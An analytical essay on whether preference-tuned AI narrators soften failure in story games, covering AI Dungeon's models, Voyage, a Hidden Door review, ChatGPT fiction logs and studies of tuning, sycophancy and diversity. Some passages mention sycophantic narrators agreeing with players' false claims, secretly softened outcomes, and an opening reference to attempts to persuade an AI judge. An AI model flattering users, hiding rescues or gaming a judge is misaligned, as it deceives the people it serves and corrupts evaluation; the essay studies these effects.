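None of these studies measured how often an AI game master softened a failure for real players, or how those players responded. Berlaimont and colleagues asked about impact and surprise, Jørgensen and colleagues about mastery and autonomy, and Hsu and colleagues about uncertain replies. The most direct measurements come from tests without players, such as the count of waived rolls in Call of Cthulhu and the attempts to persuade CriticaLLM's judge. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists no controlled comparison for AI Dungeon.

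A direct experiment would have people play the same adventure with failures either enforced or softened. The same model would narrate for everyone, and a rules engine would roll from a prepared list, so that every player's fifth risky action came up a 6. There would be three groups:

- Enforced: each risky action has an even chance of success, and every failure costs the player something from a fixed list, such as time, an injury or an ally.
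- Secretly softened: players see the same even odds, but the engine turns four failures in five into narrow escapes.
- Openly easy: players know they have a 90% chance, and every failure counts.

Players in the last two groups would succeed equally often, so any difference between them would come from the secrecy, not from how easy the game was. Comparing the first and last groups would show whether people prefer better odds. The narrator would write replies of the same length for everyone, because longer descriptions might make some players enjoy the game more.

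Before each roll, players would say how likely they thought they were to succeed and how much they cared. Their behaviour might reveal more than their ratings. A player who believes in the danger should sometimes take a slower, safer route, such as one through a cellar, and change her plan after a fall. The researchers should also record who comes back the following week, and ask at the end whether anyone suspected the game master was rescuing them.

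The experiment would have to run for several sessions, because suspicion takes time to build. It would also need more people than most of these studies had. Detecting an effect as large as the rise in autonomy that Hsu and colleagues found would require about 40 players per group, and detecting a difference in enjoyment as small as the one they measured would require about 300.

Players should say beforehand how much danger they want, and researchers should analyse those who want a lot separately from those who want little. Players should agree before they start that the game may include hidden changes, and learn afterwards which group they were in. People who don't know which group each player was in should also read the transcripts, because a narrator instructed to enforce the consequences of a fall may still describe a soft landing.

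## What commercial story games and their players show

Companies that sell AI story games can see how thousands of players react when a character gets hurt or dies, but they publish little of this data. Most of the public evidence is product descriptions, which show what a company thinks its players want, along with some reviews and one large collection of ChatGPT conversations.

### Harsh and gentle narrators on one menu

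AI Dungeon, made by Latitude, lets players choose which language model generates their story, and by June 2026 it offered about twenty. Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* describes Wayfarer Small 2 as a model for combat, injury and harsh consequences in a world where most people aren't very nice. Harbinger, a larger model in the same line, is for players who want to feel that the next turn may end the game. Hearthfire is for quieter stories, such as one where the player spends an hour running a coffee shop. Muse specialises in relationships and emotions.

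Latitude says that many paying customers choose the free model Wayfarer Small because they want stakes and a chance of death. These customers could use bigger models, so their choice suggests that danger matters to them. But Latitude gives no figure for "many", and danger may not be the only attraction, since on the middle subscription tiers Wayfarer Small can take in twice as much of the story at once as the large version.

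The same page tells players how to stop Wayfarer from introducing conflict. They should delete any mention of a "dungeon master" from their instructions, because those words prompt the model to create problems, and add phrases like "slice of life" or "nonviolent". Latitude warns that even this may not work. Its advice on other models covers complaints in both directions:

| Model | What the player dislikes | Latitude's suggestion |
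|---|---|---|
| Wayfarer | Too much conflict | Ask for a nonviolent story |
| Harbinger | Dark themes | Ask for a "wholesome" style |
| Hermes 3 405B | Too agreeable and sentimental | Add "bad things will happen to all characters" |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Interruptions and plot twists | Tell it to let scenes play out |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | Characters contradict the player | Tell it to assume that what the player says is true |

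The last suggestion is meant for a player whose character truthfully says she was never at the old mill, but nobody believes her. Taken literally, it would also make a guard believe a thief who lies about having been on the roof. The instruction could therefore cause the agreeableness that other players complain about.

Tastes also seem to vary with the occasion. Latitude introduces Hearthfire with "Sometimes you just want to stay in the moment", so it evidently expects some people to want a dragon one night and a bookshop the next. Others come to AI Dungeon for its leniency. PC Gamer's *Wreak havoc with this completely free D&D inspired AI story generator* recommends it to anyone whose tabletop game master is too strict.

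A product menu is weak evidence of how common each taste is. Latitude has a reason to present every model as well liked, and it learns about players partly through test groups and a Discord server, where keen players are likely to be overrepresented. Players who soon quit because they found the game too brutal or too soft probably never sent feedback.

### Preference tuning on a harsh model

Wayfarer Small 2 and Muse are both built on the same base model, Mistral Nemo. If they differ as much as Latitude says, most of the difference must come from Latitude's own training.

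Harbinger is more interesting because Latitude used preference tuning on it. According to Latitude's *Harbinger-24B*, the developers started with Mistral Small 3.1 Instruct, which had already been post-trained as an assistant. They first fine-tuned it on Wayfarer-style adventures, rewritten to remove common AI clichés. They then used DPO on user preference data, which they say made the stories more coherent while preserving the model's "unforgiving essence". They had already used similar techniques on Muse to reduce clichés and widen that model's emotional range.

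If that description is accurate, preference tuning need not make a narrator bland or merciful. This fits the experiment by Blank and colleagues, in which swapping the labels on the same pairs of answers reversed the effect on a model's behaviour. But Harbinger's harshness probably came from the adventures it imitated in the first stage, so it shows at most that preference tuning didn't remove that harshness. Latitude has not published how often characters die before and after the DPO stage. Fewer clichés would not settle whether tuning makes a narrator merciful, since a narrator can avoid clichés and still save the thief with a hay cart.

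Harshness is also different from meaningful failure. In the sample exchange that Latitude supplies with Harbinger, the player peers into the darkness, a monster eats her, and the game ends. Her death follows from her choice, but unless the story had warned her about the dark, she had no reason to choose differently. A model that often kills characters could therefore give players as little influence as one that never does.

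In *Hearthfire 24B*, Latitude says that its gentlest model, Hearthfire, keeps more of its "base model's inherent warmth" than Wayfarer does and tends to be cooperative. That base model was another Mistral assistant that had already been through post-training, so Latitude seems to think that assistants are warm by default and that it has to add the grit. The review *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling* makes a similar complaint about the game's former ChatGPT option, praising two newer models for telling equally consistent stories "without all the moralizing". Moralising could easily come from safety training, though, and neither remark identifies which stage of training is responsible.

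Latitude has also tried to serve both tastes with one model. Latitude's *Equinox-31B* describes fine-tuning a Google model on a balanced mixture of Wayfarer's dangerous adventures and Hearthfire's quiet scenes. Latitude still recommends Harbinger or Wayfarer to players who want the grimmest stories, and Hearthfire to those who want pure atmosphere.

### Voyage and the company's claims for it

Changing the model's training makes danger more likely, but the model still determines what happens. In Voyage, which Latitude announced in April 2026, a rules engine called World Engine controls the facts instead. It tracks health, possessions, money, places and relationships. Latitude says the engine preserves consequences over thousands of turns, so that the language model "can't hallucinate them away". Characters are supposed to remember what the player did, hold grudges and pursue their own goals.

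If the engine works as described, a merchant the thief insulted should still dislike her in another town. But an engine could remember losses and still rarely cause them, and the announcement gives no figures on how often players fail, lose something or die.

Latitude's one figure about players is that nearly 60% of early users call Voyage "revolutionary". The company doesn't say how many people it asked or what other answers they could give. A player could also call the game revolutionary because she can describe any world and enter it, even if she was never in danger there.

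The announcement also contains two promises that are hard to reconcile. Latitude offers an impartial game master, while one of its investors, James Currier of the venture firm NFX, says that "the player has always wanted to be the author". An author can decide that a thief crosses a roof safely, but a player with an impartial game master has to accept it if the thief falls. Players may well want to invent the world and then face real risk inside it, but a designer has to decide where the player's power to invent ends, and Latitude does not explain where it ends in Voyage.

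Press coverage provides little independent evidence. GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* repeats Latitude's description of the engine almost word for word and does not mention anyone at the outlet playing the game. It adds only that no one yet knows whether such a game can challenge conventionally written ones.

### A reviewer who could hardly fail

Bicking (2025), a software developer who has worked on similar projects, wrote a detailed independent review of Hidden Door, a game set in the worlds of existing books. He played its first public release, from August 2025, as an etiquette tutor in *The Wizard of Oz*. He said the early choices were not "pivotal or engaging". One option, smoothing out his gloves, had no effect on the story.

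Bicking's actions almost always succeeded. He tried to teach some wildflowers good manners, hoping to fail, but he succeeded. At a toll bridge, the game introduced the toll and put coins in his pouch in the same sentence. Later, the objective "Deal with Boq" appeared on the screen already completed. He eventually made it his mission to fail at something.

He managed it by trying to seduce a Kalidah, a beast that is half tiger and half bear, with his powers of etiquette. The attempt failed, and he and his companion, the Scarecrow, were hurt, which he thought was fair. But then he announced a clever plan without saying what it was, and it worked. The Scarecrow bandaged him with strips of his dress, and the injury was gone.

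Bicking was bored by then, and he killed Boq by jamming a compass down his throat. The Scarecrow recoiled in horror, so the game did register the murder, but everyone forgave Bicking as soon as he started being nice again. He wrote that "boredom breeds cruelty", and he wanted something to matter. That motive differs from a taste for violence, but a company that counted only violent actions could confuse the two.

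Bicking thinks much of the problem is that the game settles nothing in advance. His example is a suspicious treasure chest that the player can open or inspect for traps. The model makes up whether the chest has a trap only in its next reply, after she has chosen. She might open it safely, or inspect it and find a trap that would not have existed if she had been less careful. Caution therefore doesn't protect her, even if the model readily harms her character.

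This cause is separate from agreeableness, forgetting or protecting a plot, and a better record of past events would not fix it. Whether the chest has a trap must be settled before the player reaches it. Bicking suggests having the model keep a description of hidden facts and write down the consequence of each option before offering it. He also suggests giving it real die rolls from a program. In his sample instructions, however, the model still judges whether a roll succeeds, so a lenient model could count a 6 as a success.

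Bicking's review covers only his own experience of Hidden Door's first release, and he spent part of it typing absurd things on purpose, so it can't show how often the game fails. The game may also have changed since. Bicking suspected that it used an older Llama model and also blamed its prompting, so his experience is poor evidence that preference tuning caused the leniency. The review does show that a commercial game can acknowledge nearly everything a player does while giving them little reason to care which option they pick.

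### What people ask ChatGPT to write

People who use a general chatbot for fiction haven't chosen a product that advertises danger or comfort, so their requests might be a fairer guide to demand. *AI Fiction in the Wild* examined 573,453 English-language conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

About 34% of the conversations asked for fiction, and 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. Roughly half the fiction conversations involved fan fiction, and about a quarter were sexually explicit.

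The researchers list happy endings among the common requests, along with romance, vampires and time travel. They did not count how many people wanted danger, defeat or comfort. Their examples include plenty of trouble and reassurance, often in the same request. One user asked for a scene in which two heroes of the video game Persona 4 turn out to be sadistic villains who are also devoted to each other.

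The most prolific user started nearly the same story thousands of times. In it, a character goes into labour two months early and her friends look for a phone to call an ambulance. The user often stopped writing mid-sentence at the height of the emergency. In the published example, GPT-3.5 continued the story so that paramedics arrive and the baby is born healthy. The user may have enjoyed the danger, the rescue or the small differences between versions, but the conversations do not show which.

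Many of these people also acted more as authors than as players. The median opening request was 103 words long, and some requests specified the whole plot. In a time-travel story that one user requested dozens of times, some versions of the prompt name the murderer and say that the heroine prevents her mother's forced marriage. The user knew these outcomes in advance, even though the characters still had to face a killer. People can want danger in a story without wanting to risk an ending they didn't choose. A Reddit user quoted in the study described the appeal as being able to "steer them towards the outcomes I specifically want".

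The conversations are good evidence that people ask for both danger and comfort, but not of how often they ask for each. They come from a website for people interested in machine learning, and the models are now old. The average reply was only 385 words long, which leaves little room for a loss to have consequences.

### What undone losses would reveal

What players do after a loss would be better evidence than what they ask for beforehand. AI Dungeon lets players request another version of a reply, or erase it and continue, much as players of ordinary games can reload after a defeat. Suppose a player's thief has a 50% chance of getting across a roof. If the player will try up to three times, the chance of success rises to 87.5%. The increase may be smaller in practice, because AI Dungeon generates the first few alternatives together and they tend to be similar.

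Unlike a secret rescue, this doesn't deceive the player, and she can always decide to keep the fall. How often players do so would be the best measure of their appetite for failure. Latitude presumably has the records. It says it uses feedback and data on engagement and retention to choose the models in its default mixtures, but it does not publish the numbers.

AI Dungeon has released selected figures before. Around early 2024, when it was about to change its default free model, it reported that over 80% of survey respondents preferred two newer models, and that players in preference tests chose one of them 50% more often than the old model. These figures measure which model people liked overall, so they don't show whether players liked the dangers in the stories.

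A raw count of retries would be misleading, because players also retry when a reply is repetitive, contradicts the story or makes their character do something they didn't choose. Researchers would need to compare replies that contain a loss with similar replies that don't. Suppose players retry 10% of harmless replies and 25% of replies that injure their character. The 15-point difference would be a rough measure of how much they dislike the injuries. Researchers would also need to read the version each player kept. If the character is still injured in it, the player was probably objecting to the writing.

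Latitude is unusually well placed to make this comparison because its default options, Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, switch at random between several models during a game. If a mixture included a harsh model and a gentle one, chance would decide which of them narrated a given fall, so a difference in retries could not come from harsh models attracting tougher players. Records of players who pick their own models could also show whether the same people move between Wayfarer and Hearthfire from night to night, or whether the two models have mostly separate audiences.

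Even good data on retries would show only what players want at the moment they fail. On Nguyen's account of striving play, that can differ from the kind of game they want. To learn what kind of game they want, Latitude would have to assign some players to a harsher mixture and others to a gentler one for several weeks, then record who came back. It already runs experiments with different mixtures.

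Returning to a game doesn't prove that a player enjoys it either. The Reddit user who liked steering stories towards chosen outcomes also said they were "extremely addicted" to AI story generators, after spending a week on them. A company that measured only retention would count that week as a success, so it should also ask players some time later whether they were glad they had played.

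## What rewarding preferred text does to creative work

Preference tuning can make stories softer even if no rater strongly dislikes conflict. If slightly more raters prefer a character to land safely than to break a wrist, the tuned model may write the safe landing almost every time, even if most of those raters would have enjoyed either. Tuning could also soften stories because raters like familiar text, because they judge a setback before seeing what it leads to, or because models carry the habits of a helpful assistant into fiction.

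### How 60% becomes 98%

Developers usually assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward, r, which is a number for how much raters like it. The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a thief is falling from a roof, and the model could have her either land in a hay cart or break her wrist. If 60% of raters prefer the hay cart, that version's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

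Tuning then looks for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The best possible compromise has a known formula:

tuned probability of y = original probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a continuation, β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

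If the original model was equally likely to write either version and β is 0.1, the gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of the hay cart by exp(4.05), or about 58, so its share rises from 50% to about 98%.

| Raters who prefer the gentle version | Reward gap | Gentle versions after tuning (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 98% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 99.9999% |

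The last row is Slocum and colleagues' own example. The tuned model would match the raters' 60% only if β were 1, at least ten times the usual value.

The result also depends on how often the model wrote the hay cart before preference tuning. If the original model wrote it 10% of the time, the same 60% majority would raise its share to 87%. If supervised fine-tuning had already raised it to 80%, preference tuning would take it to 99.6%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer that the original model never gives stays at zero. If an earlier stage has completely removed broken wrists, preference tuning can't bring them back, however much raters like them.

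This idealised illustration assumes that training reaches the best possible compromise, that the reward model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, and that the two versions differ only in how the thief lands. Real training usually stops well short of that compromise, and real replies also differ in length, wording and coherence, which may matter more to raters than how she lands.

Slocum and colleagues found the kind of sameness the formula predicts. They tuned a small Mistral model with DPO on a public set of choices between chatbot answers, then had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model kept naming the doctor Dr. Amelia and using the same family relationship. Nobody has shown that a narrow majority of raters liked the name Amelia, though, so the experiment doesn't confirm what caused the repetition.

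Raters of that dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of the disagreement is random error. If so, amplifying the majority is useful because it cancels out careless choices. Disagreement about a story is more likely to be a real difference in taste, but the formula also amplifies the majority there.

### A liking for familiar text

Raters may also prefer text simply because it is the sort of thing they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and they describe the reward as the sum of two parts:

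r(y) = true quality of y + α × log(original probability of y)

The weight α measures how much raters favour text that was already likely under the original model. With this reward, the tuning formula raises the original probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the original model writes the hay cart 60% of the time and the broken wrist 40%, and the two are equally good. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the hay cart's share becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. If α is four times β, the share becomes 88%.

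*Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt to test whether real raters have this bias. Raters had scored the two answers in each pair as equally correct and had also scored their overall helpfulness. Answers that were more likely under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness scores. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values can't go straight into the example above, because they are based on likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer.

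Collecting more ratings would not remove a bias that most raters share, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

However, the 6,874 pairs came from ratings of an assistant's answers, which can be right or wrong, and raters may judge stories differently. A familiar story also need not be gentle. In the OLMo comparison by Li and colleagues, the base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as writers in *The New Yorker*. If raters had rewarded whatever text that model was likely to produce, tuning should have preserved the conflict, unless much of it was disorderly text. Typicality bias is therefore a weak explanation for stories in which nothing goes wrong, although it explains well why stories resemble one another.

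### Setbacks that pay off later

Most preference data consists of choices between single replies, but a setback in a story may become enjoyable only much later. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elkins's main example, Mr Darcy begins by calling Elizabeth "tolerable", and Mr Wickham seems charming. She sees what Wickham's evasiveness meant only after Darcy's letter. A rater comparing two versions of the ballroom scene without the rest of the book might well choose one in which Darcy is polite.

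Suppose 60% of raters who see only the fall prefer the hay cart, but 60% of those who read the whole evening's play prefer the broken wrist, because it led to the best scene. By the same formula, tuning on the first group's choices would raise the chance that the model writes the hay cart to 98%, while tuning on the second group's would lower it to 2%, even though both groups have the same tastes.

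Judging short passages might also favour style over plot, since a reader can recognise a good sentence at once but has to read further to learn whether an event mattered. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in finished models. They gave six commercial models a list of 200 story requirements, divided equally among style, events, characters and setting, and had each pick 20. The models picked style requirements 1.78 times as often as event requirements. Telling them to be creative made them pick event requirements even less often.

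Both works are weak evidence about tuning. Jung and colleagues tested what models choose from a list, not what they write, and did not try to find the cause. Elkins makes an argument about fiction and treats preference tuning as one of several possible explanations for what is wrong with AI stories. Neither work includes a direct test, such as showing some raters a single scene and others the whole story to see whether they choose different versions.

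### Habits of a helpful assistant

People mostly bring an assistant problems they want solved, such as a broken program or an awkward email. A model rewarded for solving them quickly may treat a character's problem the same way. For example, if a guard shouts "Who's there?", the model may try to reassure everyone.

The best evidence that such habits affect fiction comes from Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*. They told two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be sycophantic and recorded each model's answers to 400 prompts. Then they removed that instruction and trained each model to make its recorded answers less likely, without training it to write better stories.

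| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's view, philosophy questions | 94.8% | 43.2% | 97.1% | 83.7% |
| Creative-writing score from an AI judge | 40.2 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| Stories preferred to the original model's | – | 88.2% | – | 70.5% |

The philosophy questions are a fair test because the training did not include philosophy. A model answering at random would agree with the user about 36% of the time.

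The two writing measures are harder to reconcile. Llama's stories beat the original model's 88% of the time, yet its score from the AI judge rose by less than two points. A second model picked the winners in the head-to-head comparison, so no human reader confirmed either result. A judge that penalizes gushing could favor a story with a few gushing phrases removed, even if the plot stayed the same. Ling and colleagues did not measure conflict or endings, so their experiment supports a link between sycophancy and dull writing more than one between sycophancy and softened conflict or endings.

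Their training method is related to DPO but uses only rejected answers, so a form of preference tuning can reduce sycophancy as well as cause it.

### When the person being pleased gives the reward

Softening can look like sycophancy, but only some of it is sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that warmth alone does not meet. The user must give a cue, such as an opinion, the model must move towards it, and the move must make the answer less truthful, less independent or less complete.

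Suppose a player rolls a 6 and says "I'm pretty sure I made it across", and the narrator agrees. That meets all three conditions, because the roll determined the outcome and the narrator gave way to the player. A happy ending that nobody hinted at fails the first condition. A bedtime story written on request follows the user's cue without misleading her.

The two problems also differ in who supplies the reward. When a user rates a chatbot that has just praised her business plan, she can directly reward it for flattering her. A paid rater comparing two stories about someone else's thief has no personal stake in the rescue. If he still picks the hay cart, a taste for familiar scenes or the fact that he read only a short passage explains his choice better than flattery does.

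A game tuned on its own players' ratings is closer to the flattering chatbot, because the player rating a setback is the one who has just suffered it. Her rating reflects only what she wants at that moment, not the kind of game she chose to play. This need not ruin the game, since Latitude says one of its harsh models stayed unforgiving after tuning on user preferences. But it is a reason to be careful with a thumbs-up button that appears right after a defeat.

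Developers can detect sycophancy about facts by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. Fiction has no correct answer to compare with, so the nearest substitute is what the player said she wanted before the game began.

### Metaphors, jokes and poems

AI models also give similar answers to requests for things other than stories. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every one of 25 models. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Different models also gave similar answers, and two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

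Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested, so the example exaggerates the lack of variety.

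Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the 0.8 similarity threshold. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and almost any two answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness it found is real. But neither team collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. Jiang and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and their comparison of finished models can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of shared training data.

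For jokes and poems, the evidence comes mainly from *Verbalized Sampling*. In its example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time, that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The researchers then asked for five jokes at once, each with its probability. Across poems, stories and jokes, this kind of request produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a plain request did. The tuned models had therefore kept many alternatives they rarely used.

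The probabilities may not be the important part of the technique. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse.

Models also lose variety outside the arts. In the OLMo line trained to reason at length, Karouzos and colleagues found the steepest losses, 78% and 79%, on two tests that call for a range of perspectives. They also found that tuned models' stories grew closer in meaning but still differed logically from one another.

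None of these studies covers images or music. The tuning formula would apply to an image generator trained on people's choices between pictures, and a small majority preference for bright colours could grow in the same way. Delayed payoffs should be less of a problem with images, because a rater sees the whole picture at once. Music is more like a story, since a harsh chord may sound right only after it resolves, and a rater who hears ten seconds may never get to the resolution.

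The results for metaphors and jokes support the claim that tuned models repeat themselves, but leave open whether they avoid unpleasantness. A metaphor about a river is no gentler than one about a pickpocket, and a repeated joke can still be cruel.

### Tuning that keeps variety

Developers can change the tuning so that it amplifies majorities less. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts. One, with strength β, keeps the model near the original, and the other, with strength α, rewards variety (this is not the α used for typicality bias). Tuning then raises the raters' odds to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. In the hay cart example, an α of 0.2 gives the gentle version 88% instead of 98%, and an α of 1 gives it the raters' 60%. They got the best results somewhere in between, because the writing started to get worse when they pushed variety too far.

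*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives a story more weight in training the less it resembles the others written for the same prompt. If nine good stories end with the thief's brother pardoned and one equally good story ends with him hanged, the story with the hanging gets more weight than any one of the others.

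According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, Midjourney used more than 100,000 prompts and stories from a Reddit writing forum to retrain language models. Variety rose by 23%, while a quality score based on Reddit votes fell by 5%. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories about as varied as the human ones and similar in quality to GPT-4o's. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained model also wrote about bear princes and a kingdom under the sea.

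This is good evidence that preference tuning does not have to make stories alike. It is weaker evidence about whether things can go badly for the characters, since a story about a bear prince and one about an undersea king may both end happily. This is a concern because *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that models trained with variety-preserving methods still converged on the same emotional arcs and kinds of opening. Most measures of variety compare words or general meaning, so a model can score well by changing only the setting.

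Other researchers reward originality directly. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds novelty, variety and surprise to the quality that tuning normally rewards. It uses more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from psychological tests of creativity, and its models beat GPT-4o in human and automated evaluations. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a tuned model to mark certain passages and write them more as a base model would. Annotators found its stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of comparisons.

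### Models trained on an author's books

Training on books can also change what readers think of a tuned model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes an experiment in which 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes competed with AI models. Both groups wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, using the same 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen.

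In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors using only those instructions. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

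The table gives odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 favours the AI. The percentage in brackets is the share of choices each ratio implies.

| Readers and question | Instructions only | Fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Expert writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
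| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The experts changed their minds completely after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on books. The model had already been post-trained as an assistant, and whatever that had done to its prose, fine-tuning could undo enough of it to win them over. Part of the improvement came from dropping clichés. The fine-tuning trained the model only to imitate the books and used no preference ratings.

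But the instructions already said what had to happen in each passage, so a model could not spare a character or choose a happy ending. The human writers were also imitating someone else and might have done better in their own voices.

### Whose preferences should count

The first round of that experiment also shows how much the choice of raters matters. General readers preferred the AI passages for quality 57% of the time, and experts only 27%. If a developer tuned a model on those choices with a β of 0.1, starting from an equal mixture of the two kinds of writing, then according to the formula the AI's usual style would make up about 95% of the output with general readers as raters and almost none of it with experts.

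The argument for following majority taste is that most people who pay to read or play are not experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their general readers typical of book buyers. A company that trained its storytelling model to please graduates of writing programmes might produce stories that its customers find bleak or slow.

But those general readers barely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. A model tuned to their average would match few readers' actual tastes. The experts' more consistent verdicts give a developer a clearer target. But the experts may have learned the same tastes by training in similar programmes, and they were judging their own colleagues' work against a machine's.

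Jiang and colleagues think the underlying mistake is assuming a single standard of quality. They had 25 people judge each chatbot answer, instead of the usual handful, and often found several differing opinions. Reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating worst where people disagreed most and where answers were about equally good. Both situations are common in fiction. A reward model scoring two equally good endings will still score one higher, and tuning will then exaggerate the difference.

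Matching the raters' proportions, as Slocum and colleagues' method can do, could work badly in a story game, even though it seems fair. If 60% of players want rescues and 40% want real danger, a model that matched them would rescue a falling thief 60% of the time and let the thief break a wrist the other 40%, whatever the person playing wanted.

Following each user's own preferences avoids that problem but creates two others. One person gives few ratings, so the model has little to learn from. She also gives them while playing, which recreates the conditions for sycophancy. A narrator that learns from every sign of displeasure may eventually cancel all her failures, and she may not notice that her reactions taught it to do so.

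### Better questions for raters

Rating whole stories would deal most directly with delayed payoffs, because the rater would know what the broken wrist led to, but it would be expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 for reading up to 900 words. At that rate per word, comparing two 3,000-word stories would cost $50, and 260,000 such comparisons, as many as OLMo's developers used, would cost $13 million. General readers cost far less, and votes on public writing sites cost almost nothing, though they reflect the tastes of whoever uses the site.

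A single rating of a long story also gives very little information about which part earned it. If a player enjoys an evening of 200 replies, training has to spread the credit across all of them. Developers could have an AI judge read whole stories cheaply, but one such judge ranked GPT-5.2's stories above *The New Yorker*'s, so it might reward the wrong things. Whole-story ratings may be most useful as a check on cheaper ratings of single scenes. If both kinds of rater agree about setbacks such as a broken wrist, developers don't need to pay for the longer reading.

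Separate reward models for different kinds of writing would help with habits that models carry over from ordinary assistance. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) recommends them because models' writing is more predictable than people's, and the gap is wider in fiction than in news or essays. Base models already show a gap, and post-training widens it. A reward model trained only on fiction would at least not learn from emails to favor text that resolves every problem quickly.

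Genre is a poor guide to how much danger someone wants. One fantasy player wants her character to be able to die, and another wants to run the village bakery, which is why Latitude sells harsh and gentle narrators for the same kinds of story. Splitting raters by genre reduces their disagreement only if raters within a genre agree more than raters across genres.

Asking players what they want helps more, because the reward depends on the request as well as the reply. Raters who disagree about which reply is better can mostly agree once they know what the player asked for. Suppose 90% of raters think that a player who asked for real danger should get the broken wrist, and 90% think that a player who asked for comfort should get the hay cart. Tuning would then make the model choose the wrist almost every time for the first player and the cart almost every time for the second. This amplification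 of the majority's preference, which otherwise erases a minority's taste, would help the model give each player what they asked for.

For this to work, developers would have to change the question they put to raters. If asked "Which reply is better?", raters may answer according to their own taste. If asked "Which reply gives this player the kind of game she asked for?", a rater who hates seeing characters injured and one who loves it could give the same answer. The player may still have asked for more danger than she enjoys, as people often overstate how brave they are. A game can let her change the setting between sessions, when no character is in immediate danger.
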